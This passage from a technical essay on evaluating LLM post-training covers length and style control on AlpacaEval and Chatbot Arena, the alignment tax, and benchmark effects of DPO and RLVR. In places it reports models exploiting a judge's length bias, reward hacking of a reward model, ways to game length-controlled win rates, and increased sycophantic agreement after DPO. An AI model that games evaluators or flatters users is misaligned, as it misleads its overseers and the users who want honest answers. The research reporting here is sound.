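| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its win rate by 14 points before the correction and by less than two after it. The correction worked less well for Claude 2.1, which still gained five points. Some of the remaining differences may be real, since a model answering briefly can leave out something useful.

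The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Arena's August 2024 ranking, which included more models, and found a much smaller rise, from 0.944 to 0.953.

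A higher correlation with Arena also doesn't prove that the correction isolates quality. Arena's voters like longer answers too, so a perfect measure of quality wouldn't match their ranking exactly. The rise suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored longer answers more strongly than the voters did. When Huang and colleagues used a length-corrected version of Arena's ranking, the correlation rose from 0.917 to 0.969. That is a better test, but any error common to the two corrections would also raise the correlation.

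Correcting for length raised win rates most for models with shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it climbed 20 places in the ranking. Claude 3 Opus's win rate rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. A version of Mistral that the company Snorkel trained with DPO averaged 2,616 characters per answer. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places.

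Dubois and colleagues report that the largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, and suggest that these models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. But GPT-4 and Claude, which were also trained with RLHF, rose. Guanaco 13B, which had only SFT, fell 12 places, though scores near the bottom of the table were so close that a half-point change was enough to move it that far. The correction lowers wordy models relative to brief ones, whichever training stage made them wordy.

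### Style control on Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in model A's answer. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. All models share one set of coefficients $\gamma_k$, whereas AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length coefficient for each.

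| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has the largest coefficient, eight times that of lists. The coefficient for lists more than triples if length is left out of the regression. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the number of lists then acts as a rough measure of length.

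When LMSYS controlled for both length and formatting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to 11th, and Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th. The coefficients for formatting were small, but formatting could still matter a lot for a particular model. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone.

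In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the regression to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each model's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. Headers had the next largest among the formatting features, at 0.029. The coefficient was also about 0.029 for a very positive tone, and −0.043 for a negative one. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, and it stayed near zero when the regression left out formatting. Voters seem to have liked enthusiasm but not emoji, whereas GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emoji 87% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests. An evaluator therefore shouldn't use coefficients from human votes to correct an LLM judge.

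Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell under the extended correction, while Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama result is relevant to preference training because Arena, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". We would expect this fall if part of that customization had gone into style.

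Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The model-tracking site LLM Reference lists the style-controlled ranking of October 28, 2026 as the text leaderboard's default view. The search leaderboard, however, went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to, and added terms for both biases.

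### A worked example

InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the SFT model can show how large such a correction is. In log odds, 73.4% is

$$\ln\frac{0.734}{0.266} \approx 1.015.$$

Suppose that InstructGPT's answers were one standard deviation longer on Arena's relative measure, and that a normalized unit is one standard deviation. Subtracting the published coefficient for length leaves $1.015 - 0.249 = 0.766$, which corresponds to a win rate of 68.3% and reduces the lead from 176 Elo points to 133. If the answers were two standard deviations longer, the corrected win rate would be 62.6%. The lead would disappear only if they were about four standard deviations longer.

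Correcting for length can erase a smaller lead. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, PPO won 58% of comparisons with the SFT model, or 0.323 in log odds. The PPO answers averaged 230 tokens and the SFT answers 100, a difference of 0.39 relative to their combined length. LMSYS doesn't give the standard deviation of this measure in its post, but if it were 0.3, the answers would be 1.3 standard deviations apart and the corrected win rate would be 50%.

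These are only illustrations, because the coefficient describes Arena's voters in 2024, not OpenAI's contractors or AlpacaFarm's simulated raters. Arena's regression also adjusts each comparison separately, while this calculation adjusts an average. Still, the coefficient shows why style control can rearrange a leaderboard. One standard deviation of length corresponds to about 43 Elo points, nearly as much as the gap between Arena's first and fiftieth models in May 2026.

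### Removing too much

LMSYS calls length a confounder, while Dubois and colleagues call it a mediator. A confounder is an outside factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, whereas a mediator is a factor through which the cause affects the outcome. For a training stage, length is a mediator, because training changes answer length, which then changes the votes. Holding length fixed therefore measures the part of training's effect that doesn't pass through length, rather than the total effect.

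The difference matters if some of the extra length is useful. Suppose a judge scores an answer as

$$s = q_0 + a\,\ell + b\,\ell$$

where $q_0$ is quality apart from length, $a$ is what the reader actually gains from each extra unit of length, and $b$ is the undeserved credit. The judge's choices reveal only the sum $a + b$, so the correction removes both. The three versions of a training stage's gain are then:

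| | Gain from the stage |
|---|---|
| Raw | $\Delta q_0 + (a+b)\,\Delta\ell$ |
| Actual, for the reader | $\Delta q_0 + a\,\Delta\ell$ |
| Corrected | $\Delta q_0$ |

If training lengthens the answers and both $a$ and $b$ are positive, the actual gain lies between the corrected and raw figures, so publishing both gives a range. But if the extra length is padding that wastes the user's time, $a$ is negative and even the corrected figure is too high.

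A leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI probably over-corrects its win rates. Users of the company's chat application sometimes compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) states that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Scale AI controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, and it found that users preferred answers that took longer to load.

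Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that the regression may be missing some other factor. Better reasoning is an obvious candidate for that factor, because models that reason for longer respond more slowly, and in Scale AI's data extended thinking helped Claude models on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and part of that drop may come from removing a real improvement.

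The case for correcting for formatting in the same data is stronger. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text through its API, while Scale AI's application displayed other models' Markdown as headings and lists. Controlling for Markdown alone, which partly offsets this difference in display, moved o3 from ninth to fifth. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, but it is harder to say how much of their extra text users needed.

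Tone can also be part of what the user asked for. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be made fun of. A model that refuses to be rude fails at that task, and correcting for tone would remove the penalty for failing.

Dubois and colleagues found that a developer could deliberately exploit the length correction by cutting nearly every answer to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. All the bad answers are then short, so the regression attributes the losses to length. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, the correction raised their win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2% and hardly affected models whose answers had not been manipulated.

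The same error could occur without any cheating. An SFT model that sometimes stops before finishing its answer will lose on those prompts with short answers. The correction would partly discount these losses, so preference training that taught the model to finish its answers would get too little credit.

### Leaving too much in

A regression can correct only for features that someone has measured. Until April 2025, Arena's scores included any advantage a model gained from a cheerful tone, and they may still include the effects of confidence or flattery. If preference training makes a model more confident as well as wordier, a correction for length and Markdown removes only some of the inflation. Controlling for length also does not prevent other ways of misleading a judge. An irrelevant reply, repeated for every prompt, scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval after length control.

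The coefficients may be wrong because the data are observational, so answer lengths weren't assigned at random. In an example from LMSYS, one model writes out its working on a reasoning question, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would then overstate how much voters like length. It would understate this if models tended to ramble when they didn't know the answer. A single coefficient also averages over very different requests. The same voter may want a detailed travel plan but only one line about the capital of France.

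### Alternatives to regression

Another option is to compare only answers of similar length. This avoids assuming a particular formula for the effect of length, but it works only if the models' answers overlap enough in length. Singhal and colleagues had too little overlap on WebGPT. Matching can also make the sample unrepresentative. If two models write equally long answers mainly on simple questions, the matched win rate is weak evidence of which model is better on difficult ones.

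Dubois and colleagues tested a rougher version called the length-balanced win rate. It averages two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it was shorter. They also tried a length-normalized rate, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| | Correlation with Arena | Variation across concise, standard and detailed prompts | Gain from cutting answers short |
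|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced rate is easy to manipulate because it gives the long and short answers equal weight, however few there are of either. A model can do well on a handful of long answers, lose on hundreds of short ones, and still have a respectable average. Length normalization did surprisingly well for such a simple method, but its result can't be clearly interpreted as a win rate.

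Evaluators could also tell the judge to ignore style. This is easy, but it works only if the judge can separate style from substance. Feuer and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether LLM judges can do so, and Wu and Aji's results raise the same doubt about crowd workers. Instructions alone seem a weak safeguard, particularly on a site where anyone can vote for any reason.

A more direct method is to rewrite both answers in one style before the judge sees them. This could remove differences in tone and layout that nobody has thought to measure. But the rewriting model might correct a mistake, drop a qualification or turn a helpful table into a dense paragraph, so someone would have to check that each answer still had the same content. Rewriting could also be used to measure voters' preference for length directly, by showing them a randomly chosen long or short version of the same answer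 and comparing the win rates. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

### Corrected gains from preference training

Huang and colleagues corrected a reward model's scores for length before preference training, and measured the outcome with length-controlled win rates. Using scores for a large set of answers, they estimated the average score at each answer's approximate length and subtracted it from that answer's score. The result measured how good the answer was for its length. The correction doesn't require retraining the reward model, and took 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points.

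The method assumes that, on average, longer answers are no better than shorter ones. Where that is false, the method subtracts real quality along with the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore include an adjustable constant that lets a developer remove only part of the estimated bias.

In the training experiment, they collected five chatbot answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, had a reward model pick the best and the worst, and trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO. They did this separately with the original scores, with a simple length penalty, and with the calibrated scores. The table gives the results for one of the two reward models, with average lengths in characters.

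| | Llama 3 8B: corrected win rate | Length | Gemma 2 9B: corrected win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 47.0% | 1,521 |
| DPO, original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 62.8% | 2,365 |
| DPO, length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 67.5% | 1,491 |
| DPO, calibrated scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 69.5% | 1,798 |

The length-penalty runs are the best evidence about what deserves credit for the gains. Llama's answers stayed almost the same length and Gemma's became slightly shorter, yet both models won far more often. Wordiness therefore can't explain those gains, even if the regression behind the win rates is flawed. Preference training improved something else that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded.

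The gain that remained after the length correction may not reflect greater usefulness, because the correction didn't cover formatting or tone and the judge was a language model. On eight benchmarks with known answers, Llama's average fell from 62.7 to 61.9 after DPO with calibrated scores, and Gemma's fell from 63.7 to 60.8. The starting models were also Meta's and Google's finished chat versions, which had already had preference training. The experiment therefore measures the effect of another round, and the first round after SFT might have added more or less. DeepSeek reported a large length-controlled gain from the last stage of training R1, but that stage mixed preference rewards with verifiable ones.

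A cleaner study would compare an SFT model with the preference-trained model made from it, and report raw and corrected win rates from the same judge on the same prompts. The raw figure would be more relevant to how much RLHF improved the answers people received, since that includes any benefit from greater length. For Christiano's counterfactual, the corrected figure is more relevant because RLHF wasn't the only way to get longer answers. Any lead that remained after the correction would have to come from something other than length, though better SFT examples might have supplied that too.

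## Academic benchmarks and why preference training moves them little

An academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so developers can compare a model's scores across training stages. In the published figures, the stages that include preference training usually raise win rates a lot but hardly change scores for knowledge and mathematics.

The table below covers four models. InstructGPT's benchmark figure is its average score on the eight public language datasets on which Ouyang and colleagues tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam scores before and after all post-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives results for a Chinese reasoning model at each stage of training. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, MMLU-Redux is a corrected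 version of it, and AIME is an American school mathematics competition.

| Model | Stage added | Preference measure | Known-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | RLHF | Win rate over SFT model: 50 → 73.4 | Eight datasets: 62.6 → 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | All post-training | – | 28 exams: 73.7 → 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last RL stage | Length-controlled AlpacaEval: 62.1 → 87.6 | MMLU: 91.0 → 90.8; AIME: 78.1 → 79.8 |
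| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | General RL | Arena-Hard: 89.4 → 93.8 | MMLU-Redux: 91.0 → 90.9; AIME: 81.9 → 81.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | General RL | Arena-Hard: 88.5 → 92.8 | MMLU-Redux: 86.7 → 85.7; AIME: 28.5 → 31.0 |

None of these rows is a clean measurement of preference training, and each has a different flaw.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT showed a small gain only after OpenAI repaired a large loss. The next table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. The average also covers three datasets not shown, on pronouns, logical inference and the sentiment of film reviews. It combines different kinds of score, so it is only a rough guide.

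| | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of all eight | 63.1 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 64.8 |

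Plain RLHF lowered the model's scores by seven points on average and by nearly 18 on SQuAD. Such a loss is called an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would give developers a reason to use models that were more capable but less likely to do what people want.

Their remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during RLHF. They added a term to the quantity that PPO pushes up:

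$$\gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

This rewards the chatbot for continuing to predict pretraining text well. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the chatbot wrote, which doubled the training time. The average benchmark score recovered fully, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and DROP. So in 2022 preference training did lower benchmark scores, and OpenAI then found a way to raise them again.

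### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to the GPT-4 base model and to the finished model, which had been through RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the finished model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining. OpenAI's report has no score for a model with SFT alone, so a gain from SFT could in principle have cancelled a loss from RLHF.

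An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. After post-training, the score on the quantitative section of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT Math score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. These changes are weak evidence that the model's strengths shifted, because they amount to only four more correct answers out of 40 on the GRE section and three fewer out of 58 on the SAT section.

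We can check whether such swings are larger than chance. If two models have about the same true accuracy $p$ on an exam with $n$ questions, and we treat their scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 11 points for the GRE section. None of the 28 differences reaches two standard errors, and together they vary no more than chance would predict. The largest by this measure is a fall of 3.2 points on a medical exam with 1,080 questions. Because both models answered the same questions, chance differences should really be somewhat smaller than the formula implies, so a few modest changes could be real. But these exams are poor evidence that post-training improved some subjects at the expense of others. Counting every question equally, the finished model got about eight fewer right out of roughly 3,300.

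InstructGPT is a better example of scores moving in opposite directions. Plain RLHF raised its logical inference score from 61.4 to 71.1 but lowered its SQuAD score. SQuAD has nearly 12,000 questions, so the drop was not noise.

### DeepSeek-R1's last stage

DeepSeek published scores for R1 at four points in its training. It first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, ran a broader round of SFT that included writing and other general tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning using several kinds of reward.

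| | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Broader SFT | Last RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
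| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The last stage raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 25.5 percentage points and left MMLU almost unchanged. These results don't isolate the effect of preference training, because DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. The other 1,300 steps used checkable problems. The published table gives scores only for the start and end of the stage. Scores from step 1,300 would have shown how much had changed before preference rewards were introduced.

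The stage also improved ability more than the MMLU scores suggest. The AlpacaEval improvement is equivalent to about 254 Elo points, and R1's Codeforces rating, which uses a similar scale, rose by 283. DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics marginal, which is fair for mathematics but not for programming contests. Rewards for passing tests probably account for most of the Codeforces gain, though the scores can't confirm this.

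Another reason to be cautious about the win rates is that the chatbot was trained to satisfy a judge with much the same instructions as the judge in the test. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers using Arena-Hard's prompt format. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only clear winners and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, which makes wordiness a less likely explanation for the gain. DeepSeek also found that more training steps with the preference reward could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

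Alibaba's general RL stage was also a mixture, covering more than 20 kinds of task, with rewards from rule-based checks, comparisons with reference answers and a preference reward model.

Experiments with DPO are simpler because nothing else changes during the stage. Feuer et al. and Huang et al. both found that DPO raised win rates a lot, while scores on tests of knowledge or ability fell slightly. Tülu 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a similar pattern in 2023, when DPO raised its AlpacaEval scores and also made its answers longer. These results are good evidence that ordinary preference training does little for knowledge benchmarks. There are several possible reasons, and how much credit preference training deserves depends on which are right.

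### How much can a comparison teach?

The simplest explanation is that knowledge comes from pretraining, and the difference in the amount of data makes this plausible. DeepSeek-V3's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A judgement that one answer is better than another carries at most one bit of information, so DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs carry at most 66,000 bits, or about eight kilobytes.

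InstructGPT's contractors supplied more information than this, but still very little. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 prompts had nine answers each, the rankings would hold only about 76 kilobytes. During PPO, the chatbot is trained only on prompts, its own answers and their scores. A low score can show that an answer about the French Revolution was poor, but it doesn't contain the right date.

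DPO may also teach the model new facts, because it trains directly on the text of the preferred answers. If a stronger model wrote those answers, DPO can transfer some of that model's knowledge.

The scarcity of information in preference data may explain a flat MMLU score, but it can't explain a flat mathematics score. DeepSeek trained another model, R1-Zero, straight from the base model with no SFT, using rewards for correct answers and for putting them in the required format. Training graded about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, so the grades for correctness contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes. The model's AIME score still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which shows that a small amount of feedback can greatly change what a model does with its knowledge.

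Factual recall isn't completely stable either. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1-Zero scored 30.3%, R1 after its first round of SFT scored 17.8%, and the finished R1 scored 30.1%. All three came from the same base model. Training probably changed how readily R1 produced facts, since it is unlikely to have lost a large store of them during a small round of fine-tuning and learned them again later.

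Calling all of this "pretraining" also hides some of what developers now put into that stage. OpenAI mixed part of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, into GPT-4's pretraining data. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those models had been through SFT and preference training, so another company's post-training may account for part of a recent base model's scores.

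### What the test format supplies

A benchmark's prompt may also supply what SFT and preference training would otherwise have taught the base model. For each of GPT-4's multiple-choice exams, OpenAI used a prompt containing solved problems from a similar exam. The published example has five, each with a question, an explanation and the words "The answer is therefore" followed by a letter. A sixth problem stops where its explanation should begin. A base model only has to continue the pattern, which also leads it to reason before it answers.

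OpenAI left the exams' free-response questions out of this comparison because its method of getting written answers probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. That was sensible, but it means the scores were level on the part of the exams where a base model could compete.

Some benchmarks don't require the model to write anything. For the multiple-choice datasets in the InstructGPT study, the researchers calculated the average per-token probability the model gave each option and counted the highest as its choice. A model tested this way can't ramble, misunderstand the request or answer with another question. These faults make a base model awkward to use, but the test can't measure whether training has fixed them.

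When the model has to write its answer, examples in the prompt can change the size of the alignment tax. On DROP without worked examples, InstructGPT scored 15.2 and GPT-3 scored 27.5, a loss of 12 points. When the prompt included four other passages with questions and answers, the loss shrank to two points. DROP measures how closely the model's text matches a very short target, such as "25 to 44". A chatbot that has learned to reply in full sentences would lose points even when it was right, unless the prompt included examples of the expected form. This probably explains most of the loss on DROP, although the scores alone can't prove it.

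The examples helped much less with plain RLHF on SQuAD, where it scored 21 points below GPT-3 without them and 18 points below with them. Some of the alignment tax was therefore a loss of ability, or at least a change in behaviour that a few examples couldn't reverse.

### The drift penalty

Ouyang and colleagues' experiments count against the idea that benchmark scores stay flat because RLHF penalizes the chatbot for moving away from the SFT model. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model without mixing pretraining text into RLHF, and raised the penalty to 100 times its normal strength. The chatbot's reward fell sharply, yet its scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. Penalizing drift from GPT-3 instead of the SFT model made little difference. Mixing in pretraining text reversed the losses on both datasets, with only a small reduction in reward.

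The reason may be that the penalty compares the two models' probabilities only for the chatbot's answers to customers' prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain how the chatbot handles a reading-comprehension passage. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material.

DeepSeek's settings support the same conclusion. Its drift penalty had a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT, though the two are not strictly comparable because the rewards had different scales. In the first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, which let the chatbot move further and further from its starting point. DeepSeek kept most of the same settings for the last stage, and the chatbot's MMLU score still didn't fall.

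### Developers choose runs that keep the scores flat

Preference training moves benchmark scores little partly because developers watch those scores while choosing training settings, and they tend not to release a model whose scores have collapsed. OpenAI chose the amount of pretraining text based on SQuAD and DROP scores. When it doubled the training length for a small model, both scores fell from above GPT-3's level to slightly below it.

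DPO can be just as sensitive. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often damaged the models badly, sometimes leaving them worse than the SFT model they started from. The researchers widened their search to include rates ten times lower, which often gave the best results. Without the wider search, they would have reported an alignment tax for some of their data that a lower rate avoids.

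A flat score in a technical report therefore shows that a competent developer can add preference training without losing much ability, not that preference training naturally preserves ability. That is enough for assigning credit, which depends on what the finished chatbot gained, but the distinction matters much more to anyone about to run DPO on their own model.

Between the end of its reasoning stage and the end of general RL, the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with reasoning fell slightly, from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. An intermediate round of SFT accounted for 1.9 of the 2.4 points lost on AIME and 1.2 of the 2.7 lost on LiveCodeBench, and general RL accounted for the rest. The developers suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model on the hardest problems, but they decided that the added versatility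 was worth the loss.

### Benchmarks that do move

Most academic benchmarks test tasks such as classification and question answering, which were a small share of customers' requests in the InstructGPT study. A model could therefore become much better at writing and brainstorming, the larger share, without any change in its scores. However, the label "academic benchmark" is partly a matter of habit, and the later stages of training do change scores on some tests with checkable answers.

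TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. With the usual prompt, GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 25% of the time, the SFT model 27%, and InstructGPT, which adds RLHF, 69%. This is the clearest case in which preference training raised a public benchmark score and SFT didn't, which makes sense because the contractors were watching for invented facts. The gain depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model fell from 42 points to 11. These figures come from automatic graders. Human raters also found an improvement, which Ouyang and colleagues call small but significant.

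Scores for following instructions have also risen in recent models. IFEval tests models on requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. R1's score rose by five points in its last training stage, and Qwen3-32B's score with reasoning rose by 6.6 points during general RL. Both stages mixed preference rewards with other kinds, so it isn't clear which rewards caused the gains.

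An experiment in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate them. The researchers trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same prompts with the same settings, changing only the reward. With a standard reward model trained on preferences, the IFEval score fell from 57.1 to 56.1, while the score on WritingBench, a test of writing, rose from 50.4 to 58.7. Another copy's reward combined a language model's overall judgement, a checklist for each prompt and small programs that tested explicit conditions. That copy scored 69.2 on IFEval and 59.3 on WritingBench. When the reward left out the programs, the IFEval score was 65.7.

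Training on preferences alone therefore produced nearly all of the gain in writing but did not improve IFEval scores. The result comes from one small model and one reward model, but it suggests that much of the recent rise in instruction-following scores comes from feedback on exactly which conditions the model has met, which is closer to RLVR than to RLHF.

Weng and colleagues also looked for an alignment tax, meaning a loss of ability caused by alignment training, on reasoning. They used their combined reward to train larger models on about 13,000 prompts for writing, instruction following and everyday decisions, with no mathematics or science. Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores on three reasoning benchmarks changed by less than one point. GLM-4.7-Flash improved on all three, including a rise from 51.6 to 58.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers don't explain this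 gain, and it would be rash to conclude that the training taught the model science. It is safer to conclude that training for open-ended requests no longer has to weaken a model's reasoning. The reward didn't come from preference pairs, so this result doesn't show that RLHF would do equally well.

### Olmo 3 and learning from a contrast

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, provides the strongest evidence that preference training can improve a model's abilities. The developers took a reasoning model that had already been through SFT and tried two ways of training it on new answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. More SFT on these answers lowered the model's scores on every evaluation. DPO, with the same answers as the preferred ones and answers from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected ones, produced strong gains in mathematics and code.

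The only new ingredient was a set of worse answers. It may seem odd that bad examples should help, but the training objectives explain it. For one pair of answers, SFT and DPO push the model's parameters in the directions

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l).$$

SFT makes everything about the preferred answer more probable, including its phrasing and any mistakes. A model that is already about as good as its teacher may get worse by copying it. DPO subtracts the rejected answer's gradient from the preferred answer's, so features that both answers share tend to cancel, leaving mostly the difference between a strong model's reasoning and a weak one's. The model can move in the direction of that difference even if neither answer is better than its own. The developers call this delta learning.

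DPO also made later training more effective. Running RLVR for 1,000 steps after DPO gave a better overall result than running it straight after SFT. As with Reflection's changes to its SFT data, comparing scores before and after each stage would misattribute some of the gain, here by crediting RLVR with part of DPO's contribution.

Olmo 3 shows that a preference-training algorithm can improve mathematics and code, but not that asking people which answer they like would have done so. Its developers assumed that the larger model's answer in each pair was better, without anyone comparing the two. That is a reasonable guess about reasoning, but it isn't a preference in the ordinary sense. The larger model had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, so this is another case of credit leakage.

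The gains came with more sycophancy, which mathematics and coding benchmarks wouldn't detect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose DPO data included 125,000 delta-learning pairs and 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model. After DPO, the model wrongly went along with users more than twice as often as before, and the rate stayed high through RLVR. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the judged pairs alone. A user who wants an honest opinion could reasonably regard the DPO model as less useful, even though its benchmark scores are higher.

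### Verifiable rewards and repeated attempts

RLVR does move academic benchmarks. Reasoning RL raised R1's AIME score by 15 points and its MMLU-Pro score by nearly ten, while its Arena-Hard score fell by four. Preference training usually does almost the reverse. Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 are both trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order, so their developers can separate the gains from DPO and RLVR by scoring the model between those two stages.

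Even a clear gain from RLVR leaves room for argument about credit, because a base model may already be able to solve a problem occasionally. The usual score, called pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the base model solves a problem on 5% of attempts and reinforcement learning raises this to 80%. Pass@1 rises by 75 points, but pass@64 rises by less than four, because the base model already had a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Whether the training accounts for nearly all of the ability or almost none of it therefore depends on whether we use pass@1 or pass@64.

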